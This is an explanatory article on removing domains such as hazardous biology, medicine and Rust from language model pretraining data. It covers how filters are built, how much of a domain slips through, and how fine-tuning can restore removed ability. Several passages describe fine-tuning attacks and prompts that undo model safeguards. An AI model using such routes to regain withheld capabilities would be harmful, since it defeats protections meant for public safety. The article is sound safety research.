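# What happens to a model's ability in a domain when that domain is removed from its training data

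## What does it mean to remove a domain, and what counts as losing an ability?

A large language model learns nearly everything it can do from the text its developers train it on. A developer who does not want a model to have some ability can therefore try leaving out the text that would teach it, such as the papers of one branch of virology or all the code in one programming language. The *removed domain* is the subject, language or skill whose examples the developer takes out, and the *retained domains* are everything the model should still be good at. The model may still learn something about the removed domain, because related text stays in the corpus and filters overlook documents. People who report that an ability "is gone" can mean at least four different things.

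The main reason to remove a domain from training data is safety. Developers usually protect a model by training it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get past the refusal. Open-weight models are even harder to protect because anyone can download and alter their parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the existing safeguards for such models. EleutherAI's plain-language account of the same work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, starts from the intuition that a model can reveal little about material it never learned, whatever the prompt. However, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that much knowledge of computer security serves defenders as well as attackers, so removing it may harm both.

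### Learning by prediction

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then changes the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. O'Brien and colleagues repeated this over 550 billion tokens for models of 6.9 billion parameters, a modest size. A model picks up facts and skills, including those of biology or French, because they help it predict the next token, and no step in the procedure teaches them separately.

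The *loss* on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The model's loss is the average of this value over many tokens, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, 0.1 gives 2.3 and 0.01 gives 4.6, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not train on, because memorised passages would lower the loss without showing that the model predicts new text well.

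Percentages are awkward for comparing abilities near the top or bottom of the scale, and some studies use *log odds* instead. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), measured in logits, so a probability of 50% has log odds of zero. Going from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 logits, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4, although each is a gain of nine percentage points. The second gain is larger in logits because it cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%.

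The *chance level* of a multiple-choice test is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options. On a four-option test with 868 questions, 95% of guessed scores fall within about three points of 25%, so a score of 27% is no evidence of knowledge.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, using the same arithmetic as pretraining. The heaviest fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues tried used about 305 million tokens, or about 0.055% of the number used in pretraining. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, but it can also bring out an ability that the model already had and did not show. When a filtered model's score goes up after fine-tuning, it is hard to tell from the outside which of these happened.

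### Filtering, reweighting and selection

A developer has three ways of keeping a domain out of training, or of reducing its part in it. All of them amount to choosing weights. If ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i and wᵢ its weight, the training procedure minimises

Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

and in ordinary training every weight is one. *Filtering* gives weight zero to whatever the developer has identified as part of the removed domain. *Reweighting* keeps those examples and makes them count for less, for instance a tenth. *Selection* works from the other side: no example enters unless it meets some criterion, such as resemblance to a trusted collection of documents. Selection can therefore remove a domain that nobody had in mind, simply because its texts do not resemble the chosen ones. Where a developer filters, trains on less of a domain or selects against it, the model will later meet inputs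 that were rare or missing in training, a mismatch that statisticians study as covariate shift. Unlearning, by contrast, changes a model after it has learned the material.

An "example" can be a whole document or a single token, and the choice affects whether the model still sees the removed domain during training. O'Brien and colleagues deleted documents, while Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, mostly deleted only the training signal. In their chess models, the moves that answer a check remain in the game record, so the model can use them as context for predicting later moves, but it is not trained to predict the answering moves themselves. Because such a model still sees the removed domain, Marosi and Antal also trained chess models on games in which no check ever occurs.

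Few filters remove a domain completely. The *residual share* is the domain's frequency in the filtered data divided by its frequency in the unfiltered data, so at a residual share of 3%, the domain is about a thirtieth as common as it was before filtering. A model described as "trained without" a domain has often been trained with very little of it, and that remaining data can affect what the model does afterwards.

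### Two models trained alike

Measuring the effect of removing a domain requires two models trained the same way, one with the domain and one without. O'Brien and colleagues trained such pairs from scratch, with the same architecture, settings and number of training tokens (550 billion). Filtering shrinks the corpus, so they trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the remaining data to reach the same total. Because only the data differ, they can treat a gap between the models' scores as an effect of the filter.

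Comparing two unrelated released models can't isolate the effect of removing a domain. If one scores 30% on a biology test and the other 60%, the weaker one may have had its biology data filtered, but it may also be smaller, have been trained on less text, or have been fine-tuned differently. The stronger one may also have been trained on the test questions. Outsiders usually can't tell which model had the domain removed, or how thoroughly. By 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much of it there was, or how they evaluated the result.

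Comparing a matched pair of models requires deciding what to hold equal. If both are trained on the same number of tokens, a filter that happens to slow general learning will look more effective than it is, because a model that is worse at predicting text in general tends to be worse in the removed domain too. Marosi and Antal therefore compare models at equal *background loss*, which is their loss on held-out data outside the withheld skill. This separates the effect of removing the skill's examples from the effect of slower learning overall.

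Chance also affects the results, because training starts from random parameters. When Marosi and Antal trained 7-billion-parameter models on only 30% of the statements that name a country's capital, the resulting shortfall differed by 0.31 logits between two random starts, which is equivalent to the difference between 50% and 58%. Training at this size is expensive, so many experiments have only one model of each kind, and a small gap between two such models is weak evidence of an effect.

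### Two tests and their weak points

A study of removal needs one test for the removed domain and another for the domains that were kept. The usual choice for the second is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability counts as its reply. People without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. For a removal in biology, O'Brien and colleagues split the test by subject. They used 53 subjects outside biology to check whether the model had become worse in general, and high-school and college biology to check whether it had also lost harmless knowledge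 close to the removed domain.

Many studies use WMDP-Bio for the removed domain. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark by Li and colleagues whose published version has 3,668 four-option questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Roughly 1,200 of these are in WMDP-Bio. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help people who want to misuse it. Experts removed whatever they considered sensitive, including 122 biosecurity questions. Li and colleagues kept those 122 as a private check and found that two models, before and after unlearning, scored about as well on them as on the public questions. This is some evidence that the proxy tracks the dangerous knowledge, but it comes from only two models.

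A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of a real project, whereas a model with a low score, according to Li and colleagues, probably lacks the knowledge it would need. However, a model that knows no biology could still score far above the 25% expected by chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer earns 46% on WMDP-Bio, so they made two stricter versions. One has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other language models could guess from the options alone. The other, a *cloze* version, has 1,076 questions and never shows the options together. The tester instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, with a correction for length. A fall to chance on the cloze version is stronger evidence of ignorance than a fall to chance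 on the original test.

A model can also score low on a subject it knows something about. In 2020 a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters scored 26% on MMLU, hardly better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a somewhat smaller model that its developers had fine-tuned on other sets of questions, scored 48.9%. The two models had different pretraining, which may explain part of the gap. But GPT-3 had trained on a large part of the internet, so it is hard to believe that it had learned nothing about MMLU's 57 subjects. More likely it could not yet use what it had learned in this format.

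### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a filtered model has lost an ability may be making any of these claims:

1. *Unaided failure.* The model does badly when a user simply asks, with nothing in the prompt to help it.
2. *Open-book failure.* It does badly even when the prompt contains the information it needs.
3. *Failure after fine-tuning.* It still does badly after a stated amount of further training on the removed domain.
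4. *No head start.* It needs as much data to learn the domain as an untrained model would.

WMDP-Bio in its ordinary form tests only whether a model fails unaided. Failure after fine-tuning means little unless the amount of fine-tuning data is specified, because enough good data will teach a model almost anything. EleutherAI therefore claims "resistance" for its filtered models and disclaims "robustness". The filtered models should still score below the unfiltered model after training on a given amount of biology papers, but EleutherAI doesn't promise this for larger amounts.

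The claim that a model has no head start is the most demanding one about training, because such a model would also fail after any fine-tuning too short to teach an untrained model. Taken literally, the claim is almost always false, since a pretrained model has already learned grammar, general facts and how to use context, which help it learn nearly any text faster. The important question is whether it has a head start specific to the removed domain. To test this, Marosi and Antal gave their chess models a scrambled version of the withheld rule that was equally hard for an untrained model. Models well advanced in training needed several times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one.

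A model's ability to answer questions using text in its prompt is separate from its resistance to further training. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. By contrast, models treated with circuit breaking, a kind of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, did badly even with the abstract, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid this protection. The open-book test sets a low bar, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a layperson with the abstract, who could answer them without a model. It shows that the filtered models could still read about biology, which takes much less ability than working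 from a textbook.

The programming language Rust is a harmless example of a domain in which filtering made a model worse, but the model needed less training to recover than an untrained one would. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a corpus from which a filter had removed all but 3% of the Rust, and compared it with an unfiltered model at equal background loss. Unaided, the filtered model predicted the terms peculiar to Rust correctly 52% of the time, against 76% for the unfiltered one. This is a clear loss, but the model still knew a good deal of Rust, presumably in part because of the other programming languages in the corpus. They did not test it with a Rust manual in the prompt, but the filter did not affect its ability to use one, and the open-book results in biology suggest that a manual would help. When they resumed training on the unfiltered corpus, half of the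 gap closed with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed from the start to reach the same accuracy. Counting only Rust tokens, including those that had slipped through the filter earlier, the figure is 28%. On either count the filtered model was well ahead of an untrained one, but a test of its unaided Rust would have shown only that the filter had made it worse.

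## How is a domain found in a training corpus, and how much of it gets through?

A pretraining corpus is too large for people to sort by hand, so developers rely on software filters. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, filtered about 410 million web documents to remove dangerous biology from their models' training data. A filter's *recall* is the share of the removed domain that it catches, and it falls when the filter misses documents from that domain. Its *precision* is the share of its catch that belongs to the domain, so catching harmless documents lowers it. A developer can nearly always raise recall by deleting more, but this lowers precision.

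### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues took their examples of what to remove from 24,453 scientific papers that Li and colleagues had collected for the WMDP benchmark. They gave 15,231 of these papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked it for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. They then used the same model to classify whether each term, taken alone, related to biological risk. To remove terms that occurred mostly in general biology, they kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the papers on dangerous topics. The final list has 6,178 terms, some of them as broad as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

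The filter searches every document for these terms and passes those that contain fewer than two. This is a plain text search that needs no graphics processors, and it passed 91.58% of the pretraining documents. The strict version of the filter deletes the other 8.42% without a further check.

A milder, two-step version passes the flagged documents to ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter language model that reads text in both directions and is used to classify it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge may appear on the web in a lecture transcript or an exam. The researchers therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers in such forms, and had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged.

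The classifier gives each document a probability of belonging to the removed domain, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the filter removes a document. O'Brien and colleagues set it at 0.0105, or just over 1%. The classifier scored long documents in chunks, and one chunk over the threshold was enough to remove the whole document. In *annealing*, a final stage of training with a larger share of scientific and instructional text, the two-step filter removed about 5% of the documents, while the keyword list alone removed 9.36%. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-step filter removed 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Filters built on the same keyword list can differ ninefold in how much of a corpus they delete.

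The full two-step filter used 0.83% as much compute as the training run and took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. Roughly two thirds of that compute went into producing and labelling examples with Llama 3.3 70B. The compute for this step doesn't grow with the corpus, so filtering should take a smaller share of a larger run.

The filter's accuracy is less clear. On labelled test documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% in a test built from Li and colleagues' papers, and 44% after O'Brien and colleagues added web documents. Neither precision figure applies to the corpus. More than a third of the test documents belonged to the removed domain, surely a far higher proportion than on the web, and precision drops when a domain is rarer. But many of the harmless test documents were unusually hard cases, such as biology papers and web pages that the list had already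 flagged, which lowered precision in the test. The classifier gives a rough idea of precision on the corpus. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged about one in nine of the pretraining documents that the keyword list had flagged. If it was roughly right, nearly nine tenths of what the strict filter deleted was harmless.

Even the two-step filter made some easily recognisable mistakes. It deleted a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. It also deleted a French translation exercise, perhaps because the classifier had been trained only on English.

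O'Brien and colleagues inferred from the filtered models' low scores in the removed domain that the filter's recall was high enough. They did not measure recall directly, since that would have meant labelling a great deal of the corpus. Their check was sensible for their purpose, but it doesn't show whether the filter missed 1% of the domain or 5%.

### The arithmetic of misses

What a filter's recall means for the training data depends on how common the domain is. Suppose that a share p of all documents contains the removed domain, that the filter has recall r and deletes nothing else, and that the developer replaces deleted documents with more from the same stream, which pass through the same filter. A share pr of the stream then goes and 1 − pr stays. The missed documents, p(1 − r), are among those that stay, so the domain makes up p(1 − r)/(1 − pr) of the filtered data. Dividing by its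 original share p gives the residual share:

(1 − r)/(1 − pr)

The numerator is the fraction of the domain that the filter misses, and the denominator is the fraction of the stream that remains after filtering. If the filter also deletes harmless documents, less of the stream remains, so the residual share is somewhat higher.

| Recall | Domain in 1% of documents | Domain in 50% | Domain in 94.2% |
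|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.03 |

The last column is a real case. Marosi and Antal filtered chess games to withhold replies to check, and found a check in 94.2% of the games. A filter that catches nine out of ten of those games lowers the frequency of checks by only a third, because most of the games that replace them also contain a check. Reaching a residual share of 0.03 requires a recall of 99.8%. Removing every game with a check means drawing about 17 games from the stream for each one kept, and no developer could discard ordinary text at that rate. The same difficulty would arise with any skill that appears in most documents, such as counting.

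Dangerous biology is rare, and for rare domains the residual share is close to 1 − r. If the 98% recall of O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list held on the web, the strict filter would leave a residual share of about 0.02, which can still be a lot of text. If 1% of their 410 million documents belonged to the domain, the filter would have missed about 82,000 domain documents, more than three times the number of papers used as examples. These documents contain at most one term from the list, so a model would probably learn little from most of them.

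Marosi and Antal measured how much of three harmless domains remained in web text after filtering. They first marked the domains by simple rules, using the density of astronomical vocabulary, syntax unique to the programming language Rust, and the share of East Asian characters for Chinese. The rules marked 0.53%, 0.22% and 0.15% of the text respectively. They then used a linear classifier to find the same documents from short token sequences among the first 512 tokens of each. By adjusting only the classifier's threshold, they reduced the share of each domain that remained to 0.1 for astronomy, 0.03 for Rust and 0.01 for Chinese. To go lower, they deleted documents by the original marks, which a developer with an unmarked corpus could not do.

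The order of the three domains is plausible, because Chinese has its own script and Rust its own syntax, whereas astronomy, like virology, shares most of its words with other subjects. A classifier that reads whole documents would presumably do better, since it would not miss passages late in a text. But even a residual share of 0.01 depends on the rules used to define the domain. A page that explains how Rust manages memory without quoting any code may not count as Rust under those rules.

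### Cutting tokens instead of documents

In chess, the player to move is in check in only about 7% of positions, but nearly every game contains such a position. Removing these positions by deleting whole games therefore also removes a great many ordinary moves. Text has a milder form of this problem. If a news article has one medical paragraph, keeping the article lets the model learn some medicine, and deleting it also removes the rest of the text.

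Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They note that the language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents, which suggests that short passages can matter. They removed medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous domain, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted to keep biology, the neighbouring subject.

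The difficulty is to get labels for single tokens, since nobody has marked up millions of words by hand. Rathi and Radford used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-describes the internal state of a language model as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Often such a feature responds to one recognisable theme. The procedure had four steps:

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and had one language model describe each of its roughly 16,000 features in words.
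2. A second language model sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features whose descriptions fitted badly, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical ones.
3. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, by four standard deviations above their average. They asked for two because some features respond to health in general and would also mark biochemistry.
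4. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, and the step repeated until nothing changed. In this way the whole phrase "insert the catheter" becomes medical, and not just its last word.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and fitted a linear classifier to the two models' combined internal states.

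They compared classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are. On web text, ModernBERT-Large reached 0.812, two purpose-built 61-million-parameter models reached 0.880, and the final version, at 224 million parameters, reached 0.894. Half of the final version's training text was medical papers, but that change alone hardly affected the score on web text. Most of the gain came from switching to two one-directional models.

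Once the classifier has marked the medical tokens, there are two ways to withhold them. *Loss masking* leaves the tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, as Marosi and Antal did with replies to check. *Removal* also replaces each token with a neutral placeholder, so the model never sees the word. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, which helps the model learn the harmless words around the masked ones, but it may also let the model learn something about the medical words it reads. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

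Rathi and Radford compared filtering tokens with filtering documents by training two series of 521-million-parameter models, one on corpora filtered with a token classifier and the other on corpora filtered with a document classifier. The filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When two models were equally bad at predicting medical text, the one trained on token-filtered data was better at predicting biology text. The document classifier was no worse at its own task, with an F1 score of 0.941, but filtering by document is coarser because even a medical document contains many sentences that teach nothing medical.

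### Bad labels

Medicine is easy to label because many people write about it openly and existing models know it well. Labels for a real hazard would probably be worse. Rathi and Radford simulated worse labels by flipping each of their classifier's labels with a fixed probability, which left some medical tokens in the training data and removed some harmless ones. The classifier already disagreed with the labels from the sparse autoencoder on 11% of tokens. Flipping 10% of its labels raises that rate to 0.89 × 0.10 + 0.11 × 0.90, or about 19%.

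For each level of noise, they trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters and calculated the compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss in medicine. The slowdown dropped sharply with the first additional errors and then levelled off. Slightly improving a good classifier therefore increases the slowdown a lot. However, random flips only crudely imitate real mistakes. They leave a few tokens of every medical topic in the corpus, while a real classifier may miss one topic entirely and catch all of another.

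Rathi and Radford compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it deletes more text. This raises recall and lowers precision, but the filter still removes a larger proportion of the medical tokens than of the others. It might, for example, leave 1% of the medical text and 60% of everything else. A big enough model could learn the retained domains from that 60%, but would still have very little medical text to learn from. Their experiments partly support this. Among models with up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering gave a better combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, provided that the model was large enough. It also made models worse in every domain.

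This supports the remedy less than it may seem to, because Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their best classifier, not a poor one. The argument also depends on compute being no constraint. A developer already short of good text will be reluctant to delete 40% of it to remove one subject.

The results on coarse labels are more encouraging. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents, gave each token the label of its sentence or document, and trained a token classifier on those labels. This classifier was only slightly worse than one trained on fine labels, although the resulting filter fell further behind as models grew. In another test, a weak classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model supplied the labels to train one built on a 224-million-parameter model. The larger classifier was more accurate than the smaller one at classifying tokens but less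 accurate at classifying documents, possibly because a document provides only one label while its tokens provide hundreds, giving scattered errors more chance to average out.

A classifier that scores well on test documents may still make a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones and tested several classifiers on those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harm, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to scan the whole corpus. But when they combined the two in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly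 better on questions about such weapons. The small classifier worked better as a filter on its own. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the test. They also suggest that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples.

### The price in neighbouring subjects

Imprecise filtering harms a model most in the subjects closest to the removed domain. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the model mainly got worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss in those subjects, in general knowledge, or in prose, code and mathematics, but the filter also had only a modest effect on the removed domain. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered scores in biology and did not affect other sciences or the humanities.

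In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the effect of filtering on general ability depended on what replaced the deleted text. Their unfiltered model scored 44.9% on the general test MMLU, and a model filtered with the keyword list alone in both stages of training scored 43.2%. For another model, they used the keyword list in pretraining and the two-step filter in annealing, where they replaced the deleted text with documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of science in the data about the same, and the model scored 44.8%. Each score comes from a single model, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The same filter also appeared to raise the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by seven points, which the removal of virology text is unlikely to explain.

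These results leave open how precise a filter can become. O'Brien and colleagues think better classification is a tractable engineering problem, and their list of mistakes suggests easy improvements, such as not confusing pandemic news with virology. Rathi and Radford are less optimistic and call filtering a "blunt instrument". Their classifier finds tokens that are about medicine, whereas the ideal filter would find tokens that make a model better at it. More accurate labels would not remove this difference, because some tokens about medicine don't improve the model's ability, and others may improve it without mentioning medicine.

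Filtering is also difficult because some biology texts, like some computer security texts, help both defenders and attackers. Even a classifier with perfect precision would have to either delete or keep a paper on how a virus evades the immune system, so it couldn't remove the help to attackers without also removing the help to defenders. The losses measured so far are small, which is some evidence that filtering does little harm to useful abilities, but the models are also small, and multiple-choice questions mostly test textbook knowledge. A virologist using such a model for research might notice the loss much sooner. For models that stay on a company's own servers, Rathi and Radford suggest that the developer could offer the filtered model to the public and train a second version on the removed material for trusted users.

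### What developers disclose

Leading laboratories commonly do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford. O'Brien and colleagues found that OpenAI, Meta, Google (in its report on the Gemma 3 models) and Anthropic (in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) mention filtering but give little detail. They also found details missing from OpenAI's safety report on its open-weight gpt-oss models, which describes extensive fine-tuning attacks on the models but does not give the number of examples or training steps.

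Anthropic has published more about its experiments. Chen and colleagues describe their classifiers, how they tested them, which filter failed and how the chosen one affected performance in other subjects. They give the size of the models they trained only as "medium", and don't report what share of the documents the filter deleted or whether Anthropic has used it for any model it has released.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a complete list of deleted documents would help people who want to misuse the material find it. O'Brien and colleagues withhold their list. But readers could estimate the residual share from two numbers that are safe to publish: the filter's recall on a labelled sample of the real corpus, and the fraction of the corpus that remained after filtering. Without them, a statement that a developer "filtered" a subject is compatible with a residual share of 0.01 or 0.5.

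## How much worse do language models become in the removed domain?

Published results range from a three-point drop on a multiple-choice test to answers that make no medical sense. Differences in filter quality explain some of this range. Much of the rest comes from differences in the models and tests, because small models have little knowledge to lose and some tests hardly measure knowledge.

### Biology questions with and without the options

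O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did no better than guessing on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, which doesn't list the answer options. On the cleaned multiple-choice version, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered model, but by a smaller margin, and circuit breaking lowered scores further than filtering did.

The original version of the test would have been nearly useless for this comparison. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on that version, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. If the model still preferred long answers, a filter could remove everything it knew about the subject and lower its score by only four points. The cleaned version removes the easiest guesses, but a model that sees the options can still compare them and rule some out with general knowledge of biology.

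Test-taking skill still seems to matter on the cleaned version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a disturbance to the model's internal state that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same disturbance while the model took the test. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on cloze questions. They suspect that the disturbance brought out general multiple-choice tactics, since knowledge of biology should have helped with both formats.

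In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the filtered models know even less about biology. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the last stage of training. Training on these documents often raised the models' scores. They think text that resembled biology helped the models exploit cues in the questions. Filtering may therefore lower scores partly by making the model less familiar with how biologists write, as well as by removing facts. This makes the cloze result better evidence of missing knowledge, but a model that knows enough to rule out two wrong options may still fail to prefer the right one on a cloze question.

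### What "33% relative" means

Chen and colleagues reported a much smaller effect for their filter against weapons information. Accuracy on questions from the WMDP benchmark fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a reduction of 33% relative to chance, which comes from comparing how far each model scored above the 25% that guessing would earn:

(30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 5.8/8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's margin over guessing was 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. The same drop is less than 9% of the raw score.

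Subtracting chance is sensible, but it makes the relative reduction unstable when the unfiltered model barely beats chance, because the formula then divides one small number by another. Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each accuracy. If these are standard errors, a 95% interval for the relative reduction runs from roughly 22% to 44%.

So the filter very probably had an effect, but the model had little ability in the domain even without it. The unfiltered model scored 33.7%, which is lower than the score from always picking the longest answer on the biology part of the benchmark. Its result is a poor guide to what the same filter would do to a model that scores 80%. Such a model would have learned much more from the deleted documents, and perhaps also more from the documents the filter missed.

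### Medical exams and medical advice

Rathi and Radford, who removed medical text, gave medical exams only to their largest models (1.8 billion parameters). The smaller models scored so low, even when trained on unfiltered data, that the exams could not have shown an effect of filtering. To make sure the large models could handle the exam format, they first fine-tuned them on 122,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly about reading comprehension, science and common sense. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind rose from 23% to 66%.

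After this practice, the filtered models still scored around chance on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and on MedQA-USMLE, which is modeled on the American licensing exam. Cloze scoring gave similar results. Since the filtered models matched the unfiltered one in most other subjects, their low medical scores probably reflect missing knowledge.

Rathi and Radford tested free-text answers on HealthSearchQA, a set of medical questions people commonly search for online, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. Filtering tokens made the replies three to four times less relevant and coherent. It also made them about ten times less correct according to the main text, or up to twenty times according to the chart's caption. Filtering whole documents did less damage. On everyday instructions without medical content, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered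 one, although this comparison comes from one run.

The models' replies are easier to interpret than the ratios. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described a sore throat, a runny nose and a low fever. A model never trained to predict medical tokens said that a cold is a temperature below 0°C. The model trained on filtered documents mentioned coughing but also gave outdoor temperatures at which a cold and Covid "occur". Both filtered models wrote fluently using the everyday meaning of "cold", so a filtered model may know very little about medicine without giving any sign of it.

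### Measuring the damage in compute

Exam scores cannot fall much below chance, so they do not show which of two ignorant models is worse. Loss on medical text has no such floor, but few people can say what half a nat is worth. Compute slowdown converts the difference in loss into something more familiar. Rathi and Radford calculated it in four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of increasing size and plot their medical loss against training compute, with both axes logarithmic.
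2. Train a filtered model with compute C and measure its medical loss.
3. Find on the unfiltered curve the smaller amount of compute, C₀, that gives the same loss.
4. Divide C by C₀.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

These slowdowns can also be expressed as model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained every model on text in proportion to its parameter count, so training compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters (1.8 billion/√30). A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters.

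A slowdown of 7,000 implies an unfiltered model smaller than any in the main series, because going from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters increases compute by a factor of only about 890. The paper's appendix describes the method as linear interpolation, which is accurate only if the unfiltered curve also includes a smaller model. The list of architectures does contain one with 13 million parameters and two layers, but Rathi and Radford mention it elsewhere only as the basis of a weak classifier. If that model is on the curve, 7,000 lies between two measured points. Otherwise, it is an extrapolation. It is therefore safer to read the figure as "thousands". The slowdown of 30 for document filtering falls well within the range of the main series.

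Large slowdowns can also come from moderate differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose each doubling of compute lowers medical loss by 5%. A 30-fold slowdown is then about five doublings, so the filtered model's loss is 29% higher than that of an unfiltered model of the same size. A 7,000-fold slowdown is about thirteen doublings, which makes the loss 93% higher.

Restoring the ability may take far less compute than a 7,000-fold slowdown suggests. After token removal, a model has never seen most medical words, so both the vocabulary and the facts in a medical article are new to it. Some of the extra loss may disappear as soon as the model gets used to the words. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) needed only 0.23 million tokens of fine-tuning to bring a token-filtered model with about a billion parameters back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.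 Rathi and Radford call loss a "privileged" measure for models trained with masked tokens, because masking acts on it directly, and they added the exams and free-text questions as a fairer test.

The difference between 7,000 and 30 probably comes from medical phrases in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford's token classifier flagged at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, but the document filter deleted only 18%. If the classifier was right, at least seven in ten of the documents the filter kept contained some medical text. A model learns little from any one of these phrases, but they appeared throughout the corpus.

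When filtering starts also matters, for a similar reason. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 521 million parameters and varied when they began to mask medical tokens. Waiting until 40% of training was over made filtering about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the later, more carefully chosen part of the data would therefore lose most of the slowdown.

### Why the gap grows with model size

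Both kinds of filtering slowed larger models more than smaller ones. Large filtered models still have more medical knowledge than small filtered models. Medical loss falls with size in filtered models too, but more slowly than in unfiltered ones.

The effect on the slowdown follows from the shape of the two curves. Suppose that the unfiltered model's medical loss is A·C^(−a) and the filtered model's is B·C^(−b), where C is training compute and the exponents a and b say how quickly loss falls. Setting the losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives a slowdown of

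(B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

If the two exponents were equal, C would drop out and the slowdown would be constant. Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for the filtered models, so the slowdown grows with compute. If b were half of a, for instance, increasing compute by a factor of 890 would multiply the slowdown by about 30.

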